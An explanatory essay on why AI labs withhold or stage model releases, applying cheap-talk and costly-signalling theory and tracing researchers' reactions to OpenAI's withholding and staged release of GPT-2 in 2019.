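# Why AI labs say they hold models back, and whether researchers believe them

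## What a release decision can reveal about motive

AI labs, the companies and research organisations that train large AI models, ordinarily publish a finished model or sell access to it. Since 2019 several labs have instead held a model back, or released it in steps or only to chosen partners, citing safety. The first well-known case was GPT-2, OpenAI's text-writing model, in February 2019. A recent one is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) recounts how a selected group of firms got early access to it through a programme named Project Glasswing.

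A lab's stated motive is the reason it gives in public for a release decision. Outside researchers have often responded with an attributed motive, the reason they think the lab really had, but they cannot check it directly. In the 2019 essay *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe wrote that nobody could know that money and influence were not OpenAI's main aim. He was inclined to take the lab at its word, partly because he had interned there and knew many of the people. Most observers lack that kind of evidence and have to rely on the lab's statements, its conduct, and some idea of what it gave up by making the decision.

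### The forms a release can take

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once they leave the lab, whoever has them can run and alter the model without the developer. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open.

With hosted access, people type into a web page and the company's servers return the output. An API (application programming interface) does the same for other people's software. Either way, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the company can watch for misuse, limit how much each customer sends and cut a customer off. In a full release, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download and loses those controls. Solaiman uses "fully open" only for developers who also publish the training data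 and every other component. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that people ordinarily call a model "open-source" whether the developer publishes only the weights or every component.

Staged release means publishing a model in steps, by size, by group of users or by capability, with time between the steps to watch for harm. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a version in which outside auditors and red-teamers (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) get access before the public. The plan can fail if the weights leak early. In 2022 the company Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion on a server, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

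A restricted release limits who can use a model or blocks some of its capabilities. Labs often do both. The public versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 restrict high-risk uses in cybersecurity. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that both companies offer less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals.

In all these schemes the developer decides about its own product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving that job to regulators, but for now the lab's motives matter, and the form of release rarely shows what those motives were. Solaiman notes that developers may withhold the details needed to copy a model because of concerns about competition, intellectual property or misuse. Solaiman also found that the more powerful language models of 2018 to 2022, especially those from large companies, tended to be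 closed. Either caution or a wish to keep a valuable asset from competitors would produce that pattern.

### The motives that observers attribute

Six motives are repeatedly attributed to AI labs. In the table, "transformative AI" means AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and "regulatory capture" means shaping rules to serve the firm they regulate.

| Attributed motive | What the observer thinks is going on | Does the charge grant that the lab believes its warning? |
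|---|---|---|
| Self-image | The lab sees itself as the one responsible actor, and holding a model back fits the part | Yes |
| Belief in imminent transformative AI | The lab expects such AI soon and reads too much into each new model | Yes |
| Publicity | A model too dangerous to release makes headlines | Usually not |
| Revenue | Alarm and scarcity make the product look powerful and worth a high price | Usually not |
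| Regulatory advantage | Talk of danger leads to rules that burden competitors, a form of regulatory capture | Usually not |
| Limited computing power | The lab lacks the chips to serve the model widely, and safety sounds better than a shortage | Leaves it open |

Critics tend to combine accusations about a lab's motives. The researchers whom Lowe described in 2019 saw OpenAI as self-righteous, misguided about an "AI singularity", out to maximise news coverage, or some mixture of the three. Some mixtures are contradictory when applied to the same people. Accusing them of marketing usually means that they don't believe their own warning that a model is dangerous, while accusing them of self-delusion means that they do believe it and are wrong.

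A critic could coherently make a milder accusation, that the lab believes the warning and its press office gets as much publicity from it as it can. But a critic who falls back on this is no longer claiming that the lab is pretending. They are disputing whether the belief alone would have led the lab to hold the model back, without the publicity, and that is harder to settle.

### Four questions that disputes run together

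An argument about a withheld model usually contains at least four questions:

1. Does the lab believe that the model is dangerous?
2. Is the lab right about that?
3. Would it have withheld the model if it had nothing else to gain?
4. Does withholding the model help?

Whether a model is dangerous, whether the lab believes it is, and whether withholding it helps are separate questions, and an answer to one seldom settles the others. Independent tests can show that a lab overrated the danger, but the lab may still have believed its own warning. Replication, an outside attempt to reproduce the model, bears mainly on whether withholding helps. If a small team can rebuild the model in a few months, withholding it delays others by roughly that long. Lowe kept the questions separate when he wrote that the issues OpenAI raised deserved serious attention even if greed or hype drove the company.

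At least in theory, whether withholding a model helps does not depend on anybody's sincerity. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical game in which a lab first commits to a release policy, and then a defender and an attacker race over the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Releasing the model to everyone speeds up both sides, but the attacker still has less to do. A complete embargo keeps both on the previous generation of models. Giving only defenders early access puts them a generation ahead for a while, and in the game this policy was best for both the defender and the lab.

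The numbers are uncertain because they depend on estimates of AI capability that the researchers drew from a panel of language models. A more basic limit, for a dispute about motive, is that Landolt and colleagues assume the lab cares about defenders. They define its payoff as the defender's welfare minus the cost of delaying release. Their game can support early access as a policy, but a real lab that wanted headlines or had too few chips might choose the same policy.

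A release decision is sincere if the lab would have made it for its stated reason alone, even with nothing else to gain. A lab that would have withheld the model anyway passes this test even if it also enjoys the coverage. A lab that honestly thinks the model is risky, but would have sold it if the publicity from withholding it had been worth less, fails, although it told no lie about the risk. The test is strict, since it also fails a lab for which safety was a deciding factor but not enough on its own. Under this definition, pointing to a benefit, as most accusations do, cannot refute sincerity. The critic has to argue that the lab would have decided differently without the benefit.

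### Cheap talk

Economists have a theory of when to believe someone who has something to gain. They call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates its limits with a firm, Rayco, that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally is happiest in the job that suits her, she reports her ability truthfully and Rayco can believe her, because a bad match would hurt them both. If instead the demanding job pays better and Rayco can hardly monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

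*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyzes the case between those extremes, where the speaker wants the listener to believe something somewhat different from the truth. In an invented example, a model's danger runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and the lab always wants the public to believe a figure 0.1 too high, because a frightening model attracts attention. The lab would inflate an exact figure and the public would discount it, but a coarse report of "low" or "high" can still be credible. In the equations Wolitzky gives for this kind of case in *Cheap Talk* (2024), the boundary between a credible "low" and a credible "high" is ½ − 2*b*, where *b* is how much the lab wants to exaggerate. With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3.

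If a lab reports "low", the public assumes a value of 0.15, the middle of the lower range. If it reports "high", the public assumes 0.65, the middle of the upper range. A lab whose model is exactly at 0.3 would like the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A lab whose model is below 0.3 reports "low" because "high" would exaggerate too much. The public therefore learns a little from the report. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the public learns nothing from even this two-word report.

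So a lab's statement that its model is dangerous can carry some information if the lab has only a modest interest in exaggerating. A statement that it acted out of concern for safety is closer to Sally's claim about the better-paid job, because nearly any lab would like to look responsible, even one that is not. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) draws the same conclusion about AI developers. Explicit commitments to behave ethically can signal ethical intent only if they reliably accompany ethical conduct.

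*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats pure cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. A lab's claim about what a model can do lies some way towards the verifiable end, because outsiders may test it later and embarrass the lab if it is false. A claim about why the lab withheld the model is close to the cheap-talk end.

### Costly signals

A lab's sacrifices may show whether it is sincere, even if its words cannot. A costly signal is an act that reveals something about a party's intentions because a party without those intentions would not think the sacrifice worthwhile. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which applies the same logic to ability rather than intentions.

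In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Education of level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't study if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones do if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. If *y*\* is 1.5, for instance, a less productive worker would net 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a more productive one nets 1.25 by studying. The employer can then tell the workers apart by their education, although in this example education doesn't make anyone more productive.

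A costly signal distinguishes better types from worse ones only if it costs the better types less. Spence observes that if it costs everyone the same, everyone invests in it to the same extent and the employer learns nothing.

If a sincere lab and an insincere one give up the same sales by withholding a model, they lose the same money but gain different things. The sincere lab fears the model's misuse and values reducing it, while the insincere lab gains only a reputation for caution. If that reputation is worth less than the lost sales, the insincere lab will sell the model, so withholding distinguishes the two labs. If the reputation is worth more, because it wins over large customers or legislators, the insincere lab will also withhold the model and treat the lost sales as an advertising expense.

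Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a similar weakness in promises between states. An aggressive state can feign restraint if it stands to gain enough by breaking its promise later. They add that a signal can be accurate when sent but become misleading, because leaders and their aims change. A lab's leaders and finances can change too, so a sacrifice it makes one year is weaker evidence about a decision it makes three years later.

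CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts public promises among costly signals. It calls this kind of signal "tying hands", because a promise does the sender little harm if kept but damages its reputation if broken. A lab that names the conditions under which it will release a model has tied its hands somewhat, unlike one that only expresses concern.

The most common objection to reading a withheld model as a sacrifice is that the lab may not have had the chips to sell it widely. Serving a large model to millions of people takes a great many chips. If other products already use all of a lab's chips, the lab gives up little by holding back a new model, so a sincere lab and an insincere one will do the same thing. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, calls this outcome pooling: every type of sender sends the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing from it. A chip shortage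 also explains a release to a few partners as well as caution does. But a lab short of chips can still charge a very high price to the customers who will pay it, or take chips away from an older model. A critic who claims the lab gave up nothing has to show that it could do neither.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real lab. An observer starts with even odds that a lab's decision to withhold a model is sincere. The observer then learns that the lab made a dramatic announcement and gave journalists early access, and that it gave up sales while its rivals kept selling comparable models.

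The observer needs to know how probable each fact would be if the decision were sincere and if it were not. Say that a sincere lab makes such an announcement with probability 0.7, since it has to explain itself somehow, and an insincere one with probability 0.9. The chance of sincerity falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.44. The fall is small because both kinds of lab hold press briefings. Now say that a sincere lab forgoes sales with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.2. In odds, 7 to 9 multiplied by 5 to 2 gives 35 to 18, and the chance of sincerity rises to about 0.66. (Multiplying in this way assumes that, among sincere labs and among insincere ones, the announcement does not make forgone sales any more or less likely.)

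| What the observer learns | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Dramatic announcement, early press access | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Then: forgone sales, lab had spare capacity | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Or: no sales, lab had no spare capacity | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Or: no sales, even chance of spare capacity | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.49 |

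The last two rows drop the assumption that the lab definitely gave up sales. If the lab had no spare chips, both kinds of lab would have sold nothing, and the observer's estimate of the chance of sincerity stays at 0.44. If the observer thinks the lab was equally likely to have spare chips or not, the probability of selling nothing becomes, for each kind of lab, the average of 1 and its earlier value. The chance of sincerity then ends at 0.49, almost exactly where it began.

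## GPT-2 in February 2019: the motives researchers saw

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab, announced a new language model, GPT-2, and its decision to withhold most of it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), written by seven members of OpenAI's staff, describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Three of the seven, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

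GPT-2 could continue a sentence or two in the same style for a page or more. In its best-known sample, it continued a two-sentence prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes with something close to a newspaper report. OpenAI also reported that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable, but on technical subjects it could do badly.

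OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text, and a small version of the model with 117 million parameters, about a thirteenth of the full size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages, all of which they already did by hand.

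OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish their copy. It said withholding would only limit how many organisations could do so at first, and give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI promised to return to the subject publicly in six months but gave no date for releasing the weights.

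### What the critics charged

OpenAI broke a custom by withholding a trained model. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane explains that the field expects researchers who publish a paper to put the software online promptly, so that others can check the results and build on them. Google had released its language model BERT in full only months before. Many researchers therefore thought OpenAI needed a very good reason to withhold its model, and some didn't believe the one it gave.

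Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University, described hostile researchers who saw OpenAI as "holier-than-thou", as misled by the idea of a singularity (a runaway growth in machine intelligence) into spreading fear, or as a puppet of Elon Musk's ego. The charge about Musk was out of date. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 but left its board in 2018, and Lowe knew of no influence he had had on its decisions for some time before the announcement. The singularity charge has more support. The announcement contains no warning about superhuman AI, but at least one senior person at OpenAI had taken seriously the possibility of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI ability. In OpenAI's early days, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and one of the seven who signed the GPT-2 announcement, reasoned that in a hard takeoff, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe AI. Willison,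 a software developer, quotes the passage on his blog.

The charge of publicity-seeking, unlike the singularity charge, implied that the lab was pretending. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet reported by The Verge (James Vincent, 2019, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*). She also accused the lab of using the claim of danger as clickbait. François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the Keras programming library, similarly accused it of fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to a paraphrase in VentureBeat. The paraphrase includes no argument, so it is evidence of what Chollet thought but not of whether he was right.

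Most of Anandkumar's arguments concern the decision's effects. She told Vincent that withholding the model hurt academics, because few of them could afford to train their own. She also argued that it would hardly stop a state that runs propaganda campaigns, since such a state could easily pay for the computing power. If she was right, OpenAI made a bad decision, but it could still have made it for the reason it gave.

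Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made a more careful case on his blog that both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff often spoke about AI falling into the wrong hands, and the fake articles might have genuinely worried them. But he wrote that the lab also had a history of using its blog to publicize immature work and play up the safety side of it. As an example, he cited the lab's finding that a system that learns by trial and error will learn behaviour nobody wants if someone gives it the wrong goal. The New York Times had covered the finding, but Lipton thought it unsurprising.

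Others made jokes. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, said on Twitter that every new human could also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. This sort of sarcasm from prominent people disappointed Lowe. As a master's student he had easily picked up the attitudes of famous researchers, and he expected newcomers to pick up this one without thinking about the argument.

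It is hard to say how many researchers shared the suspicion. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an essay on the affair, describes the publicity-stunt theory as the main response that news outlets and Twitter selected for, and adds that both select heavily for anger. Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, recalled that the community was divided and that some people applauded OpenAI's caution. Some critics made no accusation. Ruder, in *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, argued that closing off the model would keep well-meaning researchers from building defences, and hoped that OpenAI would keep talking to the community.

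The critics had interests too. Academics benefit when rich labs give their models away, and Anandkumar, Chollet and LeCun all worked for companies with their own AI research groups, though Anandkumar stressed that she was speaking for herself. These interests don't show that the critics were insincere, but anyone who discounts OpenAI's statement because the lab stood to gain from it should also discount the critics' statements a little.

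### The press embargo

Much of the suspicion came from the way the news broke. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, which barred them from publishing before an agreed time. The Next Web, a technology news site, describes embargoes as normal practice, and this one explains why so many reports appeared on the same day. OpenAI also let a few journalists try the full model. Matt Gardner, a researcher in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text), complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher that he knew of had. He concluded that OpenAI had intentionally hyped the story.

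The embargo shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, but it is weak evidence by itself because labs also brief the press about models they release in full. It is harder to explain why OpenAI chose journalists over researchers. If OpenAI was worried about misuse, an academic with supervised access was no more dangerous than a reporter, and could have tested the risks OpenAI described. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a similar complaint, objecting that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment and had denied independent researchers the means to make one.

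Miles Brundage, who studied the social impact of AI at OpenAI, told Vincent that the lab had consulted outside experts about the risks. In the announcement, OpenAI also thanked outside readers of its drafts, including Sam Bowman, an NLP researcher, and Ryan Calo, a law professor. But commenting on a draft doesn't involve testing the model, so Gardner's complaint is still mostly valid.

Brundage also answered the charge of exaggeration. He said that OpenAI had told journalists the model sometimes broke down, and had hoped they would notice this when they tried it. They noticed it less than OpenAI had expected, he said. He admitted that OpenAI should have distinguished more precisely between what GPT-2 could do and the risks of a broader class of systems. The Next Web blamed this confusion for much of the damage, since half of OpenAI's email to journalists was about GPT-2 and half was about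 the ethics of releasing models in general.

OpenAI never called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in its announcement. *Wired* did in its headline, "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and many outlets ran something similar. We can infer little about OpenAI's motives from this difference, because a lab that explained itself badly would have ended up with the same headlines as one that wanted them but was careful not to write them itself. Delip Rao, an expert in text generation who had worked on detecting fake news, held OpenAI responsible either way, because he thought it had primed the press with its own narrative.

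An organisation worried about AI could have been quieter than OpenAI was. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on reducing threats from AI, adopted a policy of publishing nothing unless it explicitly decided to, and it largely left outreach and politics to others. But OpenAI said that it wanted to start a public discussion, which it could not have done quietly. Clark, its policy director, told critics on Twitter that part of the idea was to have that discussion and work out better approaches, including how to assess risks that only testing can reveal and who should do the testing. Lipton noted drily that Clark had been OpenAI's communications manager before he took over policy.

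### Past publicity, the name and the money

OpenAI's record, which Lipton points to, doesn't show that its caution over GPT-2 was a pretence. A lab obsessed with safety would also publish immature safety work repeatedly and think it important each time. The record would be evidence of pretence only if OpenAI's staff had known that the earlier work was thin, and Lipton offers no evidence that they did.

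Several critics pointed to OpenAI's name, and one Twitter user suggested "AIGatekeeper" instead. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", as quoted in Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI*. Withholding GPT-2 was a retreat from that promise.

But OpenAI had predicted in its charter, published nearly a year before GPT-2, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Sutskever had gone further in the early passage that Willison quotes, saying "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that the lab did not have to share the science. Both statements make it less likely that OpenAI invented the safety argument to get headlines for one model, but they don't show that GPT-2 was a sensible first model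 to hold back.

In the same passage, Sutskever said that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". So at least one founder treated openness partly as a way to attract staff, and researchers who had taken it for a principle had some reason to feel misled. His remark also means the leaders knew how much a publication policy could help the lab's reputation.

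Lowe described the financial version of the charge, in which OpenAI knew that journalists preferred stories about dangerous AI and withheld the model to get that coverage and make its safety work look more valuable. Lowe added that a non-profit gains even more from attention than other labs do, because attention probably brings in donations.

This shows that OpenAI had something to gain, which is true of almost any non-profit that makes the news. It is more useful to ask what the lab gave up. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, which was a research project, so it lost no sales by withholding the model. It did lose goodwill among researchers, which matters to a lab that has to recruit them, but it may not have expected to lose so much. OpenAI's decision was therefore weak evidence that it feared misuse, because a lab that cared only about publicity could have made the same decision just as easily.

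### Ordinary research and its dangers

In his main argument, Lipton wrote that OpenAI had applied standard methods to a large new dataset and that the result was interesting but not surprising. He thought any of tens of equally strong labs might have produced the same thing within a month or two, so he questioned what OpenAI achieved by withholding it. The decision seemed to him to presume that OpenAI was somehow special.

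A reader named Kaj replied under the post that OpenAI had already addressed this by admitting that others could copy the model and saying it hoped only to buy a little time and start a discussion. Lipton answered that OpenAI had tried to address the question but hadn't done so convincingly. He still thought that withholding the model achieved nothing and that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to begin a serious conversation about misuse.

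OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and nobody in the argument claimed that the method was new. Researchers disagreed over whether a familiar method could produce something alarming. Lowe, who had worked on dialogue systems, remembered searching his own model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. He did not think a colleague shown the unicorn story the day before the announcement would have believed that a machine wrote it.

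In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) gave the fullest reply to the criticism that GPT-2 was unremarkable. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, and had helped develop some of the techniques used to build such models. He agreed that GPT-2 contained no real algorithmic leap, but argued that the public cares about effects on society rather than the technical novelty that academics value. He said every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He added that the hard part in technology is usually showing that something can be done at all. He had warned about the misuse of language models for some time, but few people paid attention until OpenAI showed them an example.

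A researcher could honestly call GPT-2 either a leap or a step based on its results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to use a whole passage to guess its last word. One way to score the test is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability that the model gave to the right word. GPT-2 lowered the record from 99 to 8.6, which means that the probability typically given to the right word rose from about 1% to about 12%. People score between 1 and 2. The improvement was very large by that measure, but OpenAI also reported how often the model's first guess was right, and that record rose only from 59% to 63%, while people get more than 95%.

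Researchers disagreed just as much about the danger. Rao thought that OpenAI had exaggerated it. He told Vincent that people who spread false news mostly copy and paste from other stories, so the quality of the writing rarely holds them back, and that spam filters look at things such as the sender's IP address as well as the text. Lipton had regarded fake text as a real risk since 2015, when he trained a model to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, but he doubted that GPT-2 changed much. Mitchell, who was sceptical that such models understood anything, later tried a version half the size of the full one. She gave it the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and after several attempts it produced a fluent and frightening passage with links to real but irrelevant papers. She wrote that she began to see why OpenAI had hesitated.

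Even people who had studied the problem together drew different conclusions. In 2018, researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, published a report called *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Brundage, then joined OpenAI and was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision. Some of his co-authors at the security firm Endgame continued to publish models and code that attackers could conceivably use, and Elastic's *Why we release our security research* gives their view.

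The judgement that GPT-2 was ordinary does not show that OpenAI was insincere. OpenAI would have been insincere only if its staff privately shared Rao's low estimate of the danger while stating a higher one in public, and none of the critics produced evidence of this. The judgement does count against the decision to withhold the full model, because OpenAI could not delay misuse for long if other labs were a month or two behind.

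Howard estimated how long it would take to train a model like GPT-2, and how much it would cost. OpenAI had trained the previous model in one month on 8 GPUs, the chips most labs use for this work. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would take 80 GPUs to train it in the same time. A server with 8 GPUs cost $7.34 an hour to rent, or about $5,300 a month, so ten of them would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled this to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy a machine with 8 GPUs for around $20,000.

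From this, Howard concluded that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2. Lipton's estimate was similar, but he thought such a short delay was worthless, while Howard thought it gave people some time to prepare. (Two graduate students published a copy in August 2019, six months after the announcement.) Howard compared the situation with computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. OpenAI had invited the same comparison by calling its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", but EFF rejected it. EFF argued that a vendor can fix a software flaw and publication is expected to follow, whereas nobody could patch believable fake news and OpenAI had not promised to publish.

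Howard thought that, despite the delay, anyone willing to spend $100,000 on swinging an election could still build the model, while small organisations that might help defend against such a campaign could not. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, which would bring misuse sooner, or withhold it, which would leave fewer defences. Since he found the choice difficult, it is easy to believe that people at OpenAI could have made theirs in good faith.

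### Lowe's answer

Lowe admitted that outsiders could not know OpenAI's main aim. He disclosed at the start of his post that he had been an intern there from February to August 2017, which gave him a personal reason to think well of the people behind GPT-2, but also more knowledge of them than most of their critics had. Readers who don't know them can give his trust some weight, but less than he did.

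Lowe had better evidence when he checked what OpenAI had published. The lab had released hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts it took to produce each showcased one. Lowe wrote that he had rarely seen this in other papers, including his own, though he still wanted to know how many different prompts the researchers had tried. These disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI exaggerated the model's abilities, but they aren't evidence of why it withheld the weights.

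The rest of Lowe's argument did not depend on the motive. He argued that if anyone could download a program that wrote unlimited human-quality text on any topic, people who could not afford to hire thousands of writers could run large disinformation campaigns, and governments that already ran them could make them much bigger. He thought these campaigns work because people are influenced by how many others seem to hold a view.

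One researcher had objected that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, could have made a similar fuss about WaveNet, a model that produces realistic speech, and had behaved more responsibly by not doing so. Lowe agreed that other labs had done work they might have had reason to withhold. But some of those labs reviewed their research privately, and outsiders had no idea what standards they applied. He wanted the field to discuss such standards openly, perhaps at a workshop, and suggested a safety checklist for researchers to follow before releasing their work. He wrote that it was hard to say whether GPT-2 itself deserved so much caution.

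### Two essays in The Gradient

The online magazine The Gradient published an essay on each side, and neither writer accused OpenAI of bad faith. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society can control destructive technologies only by restricting them, because knowing about a bomb protects nobody, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know what they can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people at the time knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave that ability to everybody, and the public became sceptical of pictures.

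Zhang classed GPT-2 as a deceptive technology and concluded that OpenAI should publish it. He also doubted that it was good enough to do much harm. The unicorn story, for example, gives the animals a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang at first found the unselected samples much worse than the ones OpenAI showcased, but Alec Radford of OpenAI told him that he had linked to the wrong page. Zhang corrected the essay and acknowledged that the two sets were much closer in quality than he had thought. He would accept a short delay if OpenAI really considered the model dangerous and committed to a release date.

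Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried more about short comments than long articles, because nobody would notice an inconsistency in a short comment. Companies and governments already paid for astroturfing, or faking popular support. This was expensive when people wrote the comments and easy to detect when a program posted near-identical text. GPT-2 could produce endless varied comments on any subject at little cost.

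He did not think that awareness would protect people as it had with Photoshop. People mostly use pictures to support claims and words to make them, so they cannot simply stop trusting text. The remaining defences all seemed to damage the internet in some way. If websites verified every user's identity, anonymity would end, and if people listened only to those they already trusted, they would be locked into echo chambers.

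Zelikman expected somebody to copy the model within a few months, and he admitted that the governments and corporations with the most to gain from it were also best able to build their own. He would have let some non-profit institutions use it under contract for research. He defended withholding GPT-2 largely as a rehearsal, arguing that the field should work out its rules on a model with limited consequences before it has to apply them to something worse.

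Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he also defended the drama. He would have favoured a fixed delay if he had expected lawmakers and researchers to use the time. But he thought a lab that promised to release its model once better laws were in place would seem to be making a threat, and that a flat refusal would move people more. On this view, publicity was part of how the decision was meant to improve safety.

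If Zelikman is right, it makes little sense to ask whether OpenAI acted for safety or for attention, because it needed attention to start the debate it wanted. One can still ask whether OpenAI wanted attention for the problem or for itself, and the coverage drew attention to both. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, later credited OpenAI with fostering a public debate, but The Next Web thought that the AI community had mostly ended up arguing about media hype. A detailed risk assessment, access for academics or a date for the full release would have helped the debate without adding much to the headlines. OpenAI offered none of these in February, although Brundage said that it was considering letting more people test the model. In May it began to share the larger versions with outside partners.

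## GPT-2 from May to November 2019: testing the case for withholding

OpenAI's February announcement contained no plan for releasing the rest of GPT-2. In May OpenAI added a plan to the same web page for a staged release of increasingly large versions. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a revision of the lab's stance. When OpenAI wrote in November that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", it can only have meant the plan from May.

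OpenAI took nearly nine months to publish all four sizes of GPT-2. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) dates the last release to 5 November.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

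### What OpenAI checked between releases

In May OpenAI argued that the 355-million-parameter version carried a much lower risk of misuse than the full model, which produced coherent text more easily. It also argued that many others could already train a model as good as the smaller version. It said it had considered other factors, including how much human help the model needed, how soon somebody might copy it, and how many people wanted it for good purposes, but did not explain how much weight it gave each.

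OpenAI also published text samples from all four versions, about 250,000 for each version and setting, so outsiders could now study the full model's output without having the model. It gave the two largest versions to selected partners in AI and security, which partly answered the complaint that journalists had tried the full model and researchers had not.

By August four research institutions were working with OpenAI. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether GPT-2's text was still detectable after someone fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a particular kind of writing).

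The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, while 83% judged real New York Times articles credible. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 articles from a larger number to imitate a disinformation campaign, so the result measures what a person can do with GPT-2 rather than what the model does alone. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI had watched for malicious use and found none, but had seen people use the smaller models to complete computer code, correct grammar and build medical question-answering systems. It concluded that the release would do more good than harm.

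OpenAI's results on detection were discouraging. It estimated that a useful detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but found that automatic methods reached only the low to mid 90s. That gap greatly affects how many posts by people are wrongly flagged. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day and programs wrote 1% of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990, so about one flag in eleven would be wrong.

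In November OpenAI released its own detector along with the full model. The detector caught about 95% of the model's text, but OpenAI did not consider it accurate enough to use alone and admitted that publishing it would help people evade it.

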